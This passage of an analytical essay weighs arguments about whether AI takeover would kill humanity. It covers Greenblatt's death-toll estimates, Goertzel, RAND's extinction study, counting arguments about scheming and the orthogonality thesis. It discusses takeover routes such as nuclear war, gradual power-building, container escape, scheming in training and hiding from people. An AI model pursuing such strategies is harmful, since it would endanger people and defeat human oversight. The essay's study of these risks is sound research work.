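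Greenblatt notes that human coups often kill few people, and that an AI might do better to build up power gradually than to provoke a desperate response. Commenters answered that coup leaders want a population to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI may want neither. That weakens the comparison considerably. Another commenter saw nuclear war as the fastest route to takeover. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

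Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) that outcomes between a few deaths and near-extinction are unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin estimates that about 89% of people would die if AIs took over, far above Greenblatt's figure. But Levin groups the survival of a tiny remnant in a zoo with extinction, so the estimate doesn't show how often a remnant would survive.

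Some AIs might have preferences that conflict with human survival. Christiano's examples are an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, one that can't bear to delay its expansion into space, and one that doesn't like people very much. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI would be less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal from humans, since much of what it wanted might have lost its value by the time it won.

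An AI might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never fulfil extremely small priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work, even if doing so would take few resources. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt turns these considerations into a rough forecast, which he describes as speculative and low-effort. He begins with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, from its own preferences or from trade, and a 20% chance that this isn't enough. The chance that people have this protection and that it works is then

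0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

He rounds this to 70%. He then allows a 30% chance that the AI cares about people much more, with over a thousandth of its total motivation. That would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the chance of protection to about 72%. Some AIs may also not want to expand quickly, which raises it slightly further. He concludes that expansion has a 25% chance of killing a large share of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone.

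| Cause of death, given a takeover | A large share of people die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | no separate figure | 5% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because people can go extinct only once. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

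1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 22.5%

Greenblatt's rounded figure of 25% is therefore a little high but well within the precision of his guesses. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, mostly from the takeover and industrial expansion. The expected death toll is 25% + (0.75 × 35%), or about 51% of people, which he rounds to 50%. With eight billion people alive, that is about four billion deaths.

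Greenblatt doesn't derive his 15% estimate for extinction by industrial expansion, but it equals the chance that the AI lacks even a small motivation to spare people. That fits his view that an AI without this motivation would kill everyone. It also means that his extinction estimate depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that the AI has the motivation, and much less on whether the motivation sometimes fails.

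In an early comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that AIs in control would kill more than 99% of people and, if they did, a two in three chance that they would then kill the rest. That made extinction about 33% likely. He later edited the comment to say that he now thought mass death and extinction notably less likely.

### Whether slight care is easier than full care

Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny amount of care would be enough to save people, but says in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* that instilling it is "basically the same problem" as making an AI care completely. He compares it to a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11. Soares likewise thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost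 as hard as the whole alignment problem.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes two ways an AI could partly share human values. It could have all of them at a low weight, and attend to them once its other wants were satisfied. Or it could have a few fragments of them, such as something like curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fragments at best, and think these wouldn't lead an AI to look after people, however strongly it held them.

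The comparison with Windows fits a good future, which may need most of human values, but leaving people alive may need far less. Christiano argued, in his exchange with Soares, that someone trying to help a weaker species would notice that its members didn't want to die and would try something else. Soares wasn't convinced that AIs would care in this way, but he said the discussion had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep and warp people rather than kill them.

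Others reject the 85%. The commenter who put trade with aliens at 5% to 10% gives about 1% to care left over from training, because anyone able to instil real care would probably have prevented the takeover. The same commenter gives another 1% to help from other versions of humanity, and at most 10% to 15% to all sources together. If that total replaces the 85% and the rest of Greenblatt's model stays the same, the chance of extinction rises from about 22% to between 86% and 91%. This assumes that an AI without a small motivation to spare people always kills everyone through industrial expansion, and that an AI with one never does.

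Another commenter on Redwood Research's notes questions whether an AI that cared slightly about people would give them a small share of resources. Suppose a shopper values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. If the two cost the same and the shopper never tires of peaches, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still choose an extra galaxy over humanity every time.

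The sceptic who gave 10% to 15% uses numbers to illustrate the problem. An AI might count each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would then consider killing eight billion people as bad as losing eight million stars. But if a year's delay loses three galaxies of 100 billion stars each, the AI loses eight million stars every 14 minutes. It would therefore accept a ten-minute delay to save humanity, but not a month's delay.

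Both *w*, the value an AI places on human survival, and *c*, what the AI gives up to ensure that survival, are fractions of everything it could achieve. If the AI values humanity at a fixed amount, *w* shrinks as the AI can achieve more, so the vastness of space that makes *c* so small also makes *w* small.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people however many resources it had. He agrees that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter across the universe wouldn't care in this way. But he thinks people do, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter who mentioned peaches thinks this describes some human behaviour well, and also minds that work like a parliament of smaller agents, but not AIs trained by reward. Another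 commenter calls it "absolutely bonkers" to expect this kind of care from a superintelligence, because a mind that ignored scale in this way would be worse at many other things.

The commenter who brought up the peaches also points out that if small motivations count, small harmful ones count too. An AI might have a slight wish to make Earth beautiful, or to maximise obedience to the law, and either could be fatal. Greenblatt replies that an AI could usually satisfy such a wish and still keep people alive somewhere using few extra resources.

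In a later comment on his own notes, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that an AI's own preferences would lead it to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide enough reason to do so, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agrees that they are linked, since both depend on how natural it is for powerful minds to care about weak ones, and this link lowers the combined chance. Without trade, only the 35% chance from the AI's own preferences would remain, and the chance of extinction in the same model would be about 68%.

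## The argument that extinction is unlikely or unproven

Many sceptics do not dispute what Soares says about an indifferent AI that already controls the world, but they doubt that AI development is likely to lead to one, that an AI could gain that much control, or that anything could easily kill everyone. In the chain of probabilities that Anna and Boris filled in, these doubts mostly concern the chance of takeover and the chance that everyone then dies.

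### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay after SIAI's supporters had filled the comments on his blog with pleas to stop work on his AGI project, OpenCog, which SIAI had helped to fund. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel used the term "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring an involuntary end to the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe people out in the worst case, but objected to calling that outcome "highly likely".

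He could not find the argument for it written down, so he put one together from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with only roughly human values would probably drift until it had little or no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it. AI researchers call this a hard takeoff.
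4. Unless the AGI was provably friendly at the start, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel accepted that anyone who believed all four claims should believe the Scary Idea. But the fourth claim contains most of that conclusion, and the first two are reasons to believe the fourth. The first applies to an AGI whose values are nothing like ours, and the second to one whose values are close to ours.

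He called the first premise "reasonably plausible" but wasn't convinced. He thought broad intelligence might give an AI a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing other minds, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. The premise also matters only if building an AGI is at all like picking a mind at random.

Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and will probably keep changing alongside AGI. History does show that people's values can change a great deal without those people wanting humanity gone. But those people were all human and had an obvious interest in human survival. Goertzel's argument also covers only values that change gradually. Developers could get an AGI's values wrong from the start, and the robustness of human values offers no protection if the AGI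 never had them.

He thought a hard takeoff was possible but couldn't put odds on it. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress up to that point. Developers have since released a long series of steadily more capable systems, which is closer to what he expected than to a leap from a weak system to an overwhelming one. This doesn't show what happens after human-level AGI, when he thought a takeoff might come. Gradual progress gives people time to learn, but it isn't safe in itself. Christiano expects a slow, contested takeover to kill more people than a sudden one.

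Goertzel wanted to use that time for experiments. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was, and thought it would depend on features of AGI that nobody had yet identified. He proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, and studying both their ethics and their thinking. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

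Goertzel's best point is that showing that something frightening is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. Later work partly answered his complaint that there was no clear argument. Bostrom, whom he listed among those who did not accept the Scary Idea, published the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses two years later, and Carlsmith set out a full chain of premises in 2021. But Bostrom's theses don't establish how often developers would build a dangerous AI, and Carlsmith's probabilities are his own judgements.

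The point also undermines the step from "unproven" to "unlikely". If Goertzel couldn't estimate the odds of a takeoff, or of a good outcome after one, he had no grounds for calling extinction unlikely either. For most of the essay he claims only that the case is unproven, but near the end he calls it an extremely bad idea to hold back AGI out of speculative concern, given the diseases it could cure and the lives it could lengthen. This conclusion holds only if extinction is improbable enough for those benefits to outweigh the risk, which he hadn't shown.

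He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Any proof would assume laws of physics that scientists might later revise, and "friendliness" is too vague to state mathematically. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic computers would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build. These are good reasons not to make proof a condition of all AGI research. But someone who accepts the fourth premise would conclude that if nobody can prove any AGI friendly, every AGI is dangerous.

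Goertzel worried more about malicious people using early AGIs for mass destruction. A *Lancet* study covered in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) likewise lists malicious use of AI and nuclear war as extinction threats this century, but describes both as unlikely.

### Whether AGI is an illusion

Milton Mueller, a public policy scholar at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that AGI is an illusion that distorts digital governance and distracts from it. He traces the fear of extinction to three mistakes. People imagine that a machine's intelligence could be general without limit, that the machine would develop its own goals and survival instinct and turn against its makers, and that its superior reasoning would give it power over physical resources and institutions.

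Within months, a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had already arrived. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) says the commentary judged large language models by the standard people use to recognise general intelligence in one another, and did not require perfection or superintelligence. Salvaggio rejects the commentary's conclusion, which he says relies on functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works and behaves, whatever it is made of.

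The extinction argument does not depend on the answer to this question. Carlsmith's version requires a system that can plan and can outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power. Such a system could be dangerous without having anything worth calling general intelligence or understanding, so Mueller's first objection is mostly about terminology.

His second point looks weaker in late 2026 than when he published it. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) wrote in September that AIs hacking their way out of their containers, the restricted computer environments that developers run them in, was "already happening". Butterick is a lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies. He calls forecasts based on films about evil machines the "Skynet fallacy", and expects a catastrophe to come from failed alignment sooner than from a malignant AI. Breaking out of a container doesn't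 show that an AI wants to survive, since it might break out because that is the quickest way to finish a task. But Bostrom's pi-calculator would protect itself without valuing its survival for its own sake. Mueller is right that people too readily imagine human drives in machines, but the argument from indifference doesn't depend on those drives.

Mueller's objection about power is the most serious. To act on the physical world, an AI needs factories, electricity and robots, and until it has enough robots, it needs people who will do what it wants. MIRI's picture of scientists who do 200 years of thinking every week doesn't show how an AI would carry out the physical steps. Still, an AI wouldn't need unlimited power to take over. Humans came to dominate every other large animal with spears and fire, so Mueller would have to show that an AI's power would be too little for a takeover.

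Other critics examine the origins of the idea of runaway AGI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace it to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's. In their account of Vinge's future, AI would quickly pass from human to superhuman intelligence, and people would then either become like gods or be casually eliminated. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats MIRI's forecast as one of three "imaginaries", visions of the future that influence how people govern technology. These origins may help explain why the idea is so influential in the AI industry, but they are not evidence that it is false, since some things first imagined in fiction, such as travel to the Moon, later happened.

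### Whether institutions would slow it down

A milder form of scepticism accepts that AI will become very capable. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), objects to treating AI as a separate species. It calls AI a "normal" technology, as it does electricity and the internet, so the label doesn't imply that AI will change little.

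Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations can adapt. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They use the term "technological determinism" for the view that a superintelligence would overcome such bottlenecks. They find this view among AI company chiefs and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing down capabilities.

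If they are right, takeover is less likely, because people would have more time to notice a dangerous system and respond. Kapoor and colleagues want to use that time. They consider alignment only one of several defences society needs, and call resilience the most neglected.

They support this with tests of whether AI can automate AI research, which a hard takeoff would require. Most such tests use tasks where success is easy to check, and AI systems have improved rapidly on them. Kapoor and colleagues instead had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. This is direct evidence that these agents couldn't yet replace human researchers. It is weaker evidence against rapid self-improvement, because AI can speed up research a good deal by helping with the parts that are easy to check, such as making training code run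 faster. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment as models improve.

*Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the general public. About 80% of each group thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026. Agreement among such different groups is some evidence that AI will not transform the world soon, but the question covered only the next few years. The forecast is also compatible with a sudden takeover in 2031, since the world could look ordinary until shortly before it.

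The example of clinical trials also shows a weakness in the institutional view. A drug company waits for the results because it can't legally sell the drug without them. An AI acting against its developers' intentions would not seek approval, so laws would restrain it only if people could enforce them, though physical limits would remain, such as the time it takes to build a factory. The view is therefore most convincing about AI that people deploy openly and less convincing about AI that hides what it is doing. But anyone who replies that bottlenecks don't matter because a superintelligence would be all-powerful is assuming what an argument for takeover has to prove.

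### How hard it would be to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

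They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. That contradicts the *Lancet* study, which lists nuclear war as an extinction threat. They also found that people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But they did not rule out extinction from disease, and they thought an AI that deliberately overheated the planet could leave nowhere for people to live.

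Extinction would be hard to cause, by Vermeer's numbers. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the minimum were 4,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity to leave too few survivors. People who saw such a disease coming would also isolate themselves.

The RAND team was trying to refute the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI causes human extinction, which would take only one good scenario. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report leaves open whether disease could kill everyone and describes deliberate overheating of the planet as a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis. RAND therefore found that extinction would be extremely difficult to bring about, but not that it would be impossible. RAND's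 Vermeer also says it isn't absurd to think AI could one day kill us all.

According to RAND's analysis, an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would need four things to succeed: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer finds it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by mistake.

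An AI that had already taken over would control physical systems, would no longer need to hide, and might not need people. Most of the obstacles that RAND identified are therefore obstacles to takeover, and they are much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

The need for an objective is different, because an indifferent AI doesn't have extinction as a goal. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. If that were true of every possible scenario, indifference alone could never kill everyone. But the finding reflects the threats RAND chose to study, which don't include the danger MIRI describes, in which an industry keeps growing until its waste heat makes Earth uninhabitable.

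### Five kinds of story

Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman compiled their taxonomy because people who hear that AI could cause extinction often ask how. They wrote a story for each of its five classes.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | How many die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, and machines take over farmland | Most of the people still alive by then |
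| States | Automated defences escalate border incidents into a world war | Almost everyone |
| Institutions | Robotics companies go to war with governments | Most people |
| Individuals | Small groups who want humanity gone carry out an attack with AI help | Most people or everyone |
| AI | Two AIs win a war for control, then use living things as fuel and building material | Everyone |

Only the last clearly ends in extinction. That fits RAND's view that the final survivors are much harder to kill than everyone else, but it is weak support. Critch and Tsimerman were writing about "omnicide", which they define as the killing of all or almost all humans, so they had no need to show that everyone dies.

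In the first story, no AI sets out to exterminate people. Governments grant robots legal rights, the robots outcompete human workers, and people lose both their wages and the influence of their votes. Solar panels then become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects. Something similar happened to American farm horses. The story shows how people could die in enormous numbers without anyone intending to cause extinction, which is RAND's first requirement. It isn't a takeover as Redwood Research defines one, because people hand over most of the power legally. It also requires governments almost everywhere to let farming collapse. A few countries that protected their farmland could keep many millions alive, so Kapoor and colleagues' point about institutions applies strongly here.

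Soares's argument is closer to the last story, where AIs harvest the biosphere because it is useful to them. Critch and Tsimerman nevertheless class this as intentional. They borrow a rule from homicide law, under which someone who means to kill one person and kills many others in the process is guilty of murdering them all. An indifferent AI that killed people to win control would belong in the same class as an AI that hated them. The taxonomy helps identify different ways to prevent a disaster, but it can't show how often indifference would be enough to cause one.

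Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, and say that people can work to prevent all of these outcomes. Goertzel's distinction between the possible and the likely applies to every story in the table. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before, has only about an 11% chance of happening. The chance that at least one story happens could still be much higher, because there may be a great many of them.

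### Planners and growing industries

People have survived every plague, famine and ice age so far. A common reply is that none of those disasters was deliberate, whereas an AI could learn from a failed attempt to kill everyone and plan another. The Sociable quotes RAND's own warning that an adversary might combine several methods. If three disasters each spared one person in a thousand, and surviving one had no bearing on surviving the next, only eight people would be left alive. In practice, the same remote, well-supplied communities would tend to survive all three, so the number would be much higher.

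The Existential Risk Observatory takes the reply further in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that people who lost control to an AI would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out whatever it planned. It adds that many historical genocides show how little technology it takes to kill a population once you control it.

This is a strong answer to anyone who relies on bunkers and remote islands, since no shelter lasts for billions of years. But it starts after the AI has won, and most of RAND's obstacles come before that. It also assumes the AI would have a motive to kill the last survivors. The people who committed genocide wanted their victims dead, but an indifferent AI that was completely secure would have little reason to hunt survivors down, even with billions of years to do it.

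An AI's growing industry could kill the survivors even if the AI never looked for them. Being spread out protects people from dangers that differ from place to place, such as a disease or a bomb, much more than from a change to the whole planet. If the AI's industry on Earth doubled its energy use about 13 times from today's level, the planet would warm by about 55°C. The South Pole now averages about −49°C, so if the warming were the same everywhere, it would reach about 6°C, and Vermeer's suggestion of moving to the poles would still work as far as temperature is concerned. One more doubling would bring the total warming to more than 90°C and the South Pole's average to above 40°C, which is hotter than almost anywhere people live today.

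Past survival is therefore very poor evidence about an industry that keeps growing. But predicting extinction from this growth requires assuming that people can't stop the industry, that the AI lacks even a small motivation to protect them, and that the industry keeps expanding on Earth instead of moving into space. If the industry stopped growing after ten doublings, the planet would warm by roughly 10°C. That could kill billions of people, but it would leave large areas cool enough to live in.

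## What minds in general are like

Some people point to the huge variety of possible minds to defend the assumption that an AI would lack even a small motivation to protect people. Their claim is the first premise Goertzel reconstructed, about a mind picked at random, and it means little unless there is a sensible way to pick one.

### The space of possible minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published a paper on the structure of that space in 1984. Shanahan (2018) explains in *The Space of Possible Minds* that it includes the minds that have arisen on Earth, any alien minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone could build. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, Sloman urged researchers to study many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, and to work out what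 requirements each kind meets, which can be done without estimating how common any kind is.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky warned against saying that all minds do something or that none do. He drew a map on which all of humanity fits into a tiny dot, and wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Even among minds whose designs fit into a trillion bits, the number of possible designs has about 300 billion digits. Any one of those designs could make a claim about all minds false, or make a claim that at least one mind has some property true.

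This is a good reason to believe that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and a good reply to anyone who is sure every AI would be kind. It doesn't show what share of possible minds are indifferent, or how likely developers are to build one.

### Why "random" needs a measure

Picking something at random requires a probability measure, a rule for dividing the total probability among the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) shows why with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

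- If you pick the two end points at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method of generalising about minds treats something as equally likely, and nothing in the question of what minds in general are like favours one method over another. The question has no answer until somebody specifies what to treat as equally likely.

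*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats minds as software and shows that there are infinitely many. They cannot all be equally likely, because their probabilities would add up to more than 100% if each were above zero, and to zero if each were zero. Any way of choosing a mind at random must therefore make some minds more likely than others.

The choice matters even when there are few possibilities. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible goals and only ten of them give any weight to human survival.

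| Kind of goal | How many | Bits needed to describe each one | Passages of human text expressing each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and indifferent, such as calculating pi | 4 | 5 | 50 |
| Complicated and indifferent | 986 | 15 | 1 |
| Gives weight to human survival | 10 | 10 | 600 |

If every goal is equally likely, the chance of getting one that gives weight to human survival is 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

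If simpler goals are more likely, a common rule is to halve a goal's weight for every extra bit in its description. The chance is then

(10 × 2⁻¹⁰) / (4 × 2⁻⁵ + 986 × 2⁻¹⁵ + 10 × 2⁻¹⁰) = 5.9%

But the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a short word for "people", the ten goals might take only 6 bits each, and the chance would rise to about 50%.

If training on human text produces goals in proportion to how many passages express them, the chance is 6,000 out of 7,186, or 83%.

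The 1,000 goals are the same each time, so counting the indifferent ones can't settle which answer is right. Bostrom in effect favours simplicity when he says it would be easier to build an AI that calculates pi than one with human-like values. The 83% depends on an at least equally contentious assumption that an AI trained on text comes to share the goals it reads about and doesn't just learn to write about them.

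A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure, unless the measure had a lot of very specific information built into it. That seems right for measures chosen in ignorance, but training supplies a lot of specific information, much of it about people. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Most possible strings of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce a legless blob of brain, yet most animals that clever have legs, because natural selection favoured legs. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the counting argument to a creationist one. A protein made of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, very few of which do anything useful, and creationists conclude that life can't have evolved because they leave out selection.

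The commenter's illustrative estimates also depend almost entirely on beliefs about training, rather than on how many unfriendly minds are possible. The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent neural network is friendly at one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but raised it to roughly 20% for a network first trained on human data, and to perhaps 50% after further training.

### Counting goals and counting networks

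A more careful counting argument considers only AIs that do well in training. Carlsmith discussed it in a report on scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. An AI that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims must have fairly specific goals, but almost any long-term goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well until it was safe to stop. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. The same reasoning applies to indifference, since most of the goals a schemer might have would have nothing to do with people.

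Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums, each adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to answer all the sums while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways give arbitrary answers to the other sums, each with a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. Counting therefore suggests that the network should fail on sums it hasn't seen, but such networks do learn to add.

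Networks that fail this way exist. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on everything else. These networks were almost perfect on the training examples but got less than 53% of new ones right, when guessing would have got 50%. An ordinary network scored 98.5% on new examples. The bad networks often had internal settings similar to the good one's, but ordinary training did not produce them.

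Evan Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or network settings that produce each pattern of answers, because a simple pattern can be produced in many more ways. Storing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, whereas a program that adds might take 1,000. If each program is 20,000 bits long, one that stores the answers has 6,000 bits left over, which can be anything, and one that adds has 19,000. Programs that add therefore outnumber those that memorise by about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ to one, so counting programs gives the right prediction.

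This answer saves the counting argument, but only by turning it into an argument about simplicity. Whether indifference follows then depends on how many extra bits a network that has already learned a great deal about people would need to care about them. Nobody understands training well enough to say how many that is.

Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that training can correct a network that adds wrongly because the network gives wrong answers. But an AI that wanted to make everything black, and understood that it was in training, would give the right answers in order to keep its goal, so training would have nothing to correct. This is a strong point about an AI that already has its own goal and the ability to scheme, but the AI must have got that goal earlier, when it was less capable and a bad goal was more likely to show in its behaviour.

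A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows what training can do at that stage. The AI was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the AI had learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Putting the coin somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned to go for the coin. This was a very simple system, and its developers knew exactly what mistake to look for.

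Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible bad goals is, by itself, almost no evidence that an AI will have one. They also put the chance that future AIs will start scheming without anyone intending it at 0.1% or less, which doesn't follow, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't show that scheming is rare. They do offer some evidence that it's rare, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, but they only sketch it.

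### Whether intelligence brings morality

Even if most possible minds are indifferent, highly intelligent ones might not be. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a highly intelligent mind could be indifferent, since it allows almost any final goal at almost any level of intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

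In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally, because an agent whose goal was to become much less intelligent wouldn't remain a superintelligence for long. He instead argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that isn't hopelessly complicated and doesn't refer to their own intelligence. Anyone who denies this for some goal would have to believe that a whole society with a million years and enormous resources could never build an efficient AI with that goal, a view few people would want to defend.

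But we can't infer how often such agents would appear from the fact that they can exist. Armstrong says that real developers will aim for a narrow range of goals, and that the orthogonality thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise describes the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare. If the thesis is true, people can't assume that a superintelligence would be good, but they have no reason to assume that it would be indifferent either.

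Müller and Cannon argue that people can ask whether their own goals are sensible, so a superintelligence could too, and it might then see that making paperclips isn't worthwhile. Leonard Dung, another defender of the thesis, replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that understanding morality is different from caring about it. An AI that wanted only paperclips could write excellent papers on ethics and still have no reason to change its goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

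This reply works less well against Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He cites research on psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Railton accepts that someone could build an immoral superintelligence, but if his suggestion is right, AIs that become highly intelligent would usually acquire moral abilities along the way. Dung acknowledges that this would undermine the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence, even if the orthogonality thesis were true. He again answers that an AI could have moral abilities without being motivated to act morally. Railton's evidence comes from human brains, and nobody knows whether it applies to AI.

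Dung also considers an argument by the mathematician Olle Häggström. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence would want to act morally. Dung answers that the last premise is only about when a judgement counts as sincere. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, philosophers who accept the premise would say that it hadn't really made a moral judgement, but everyone would still be dead.

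In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel returned to his idea that intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe. He said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse seemed a "stupid" goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of SIAI, replied that it was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals, and that an AI with that goal would be acting intelligently by pursuing it. Goertzel admitted that he was reporting an intuition, and he gave no reason to think a superintelligence would share it.

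History offers some weak evidence about whether intelligence leads to good values. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved badly include the physicist Philipp Lenard, who supported the Nazis, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. The Nazis also persecuted many great scientists, which gave them personal reasons to oppose the regime. Clever people share their basic emotions with everyone else, so we can't learn from them what intelligence does without those emotions.

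A newer objection is specific to language models. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He adds that any intelligence needs values to tell it what is relevant, since it would otherwise face too many possibilities to consider. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites language models' strong moral understanding as a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would take a badly worded goal literally. These are good reasons not to picture a future AI as a paperclip maximizer with no knowledge of ethics. But human text also expresses cruelty and indifference, and a sense of what is relevant to a task needn't include concern for the people affected.

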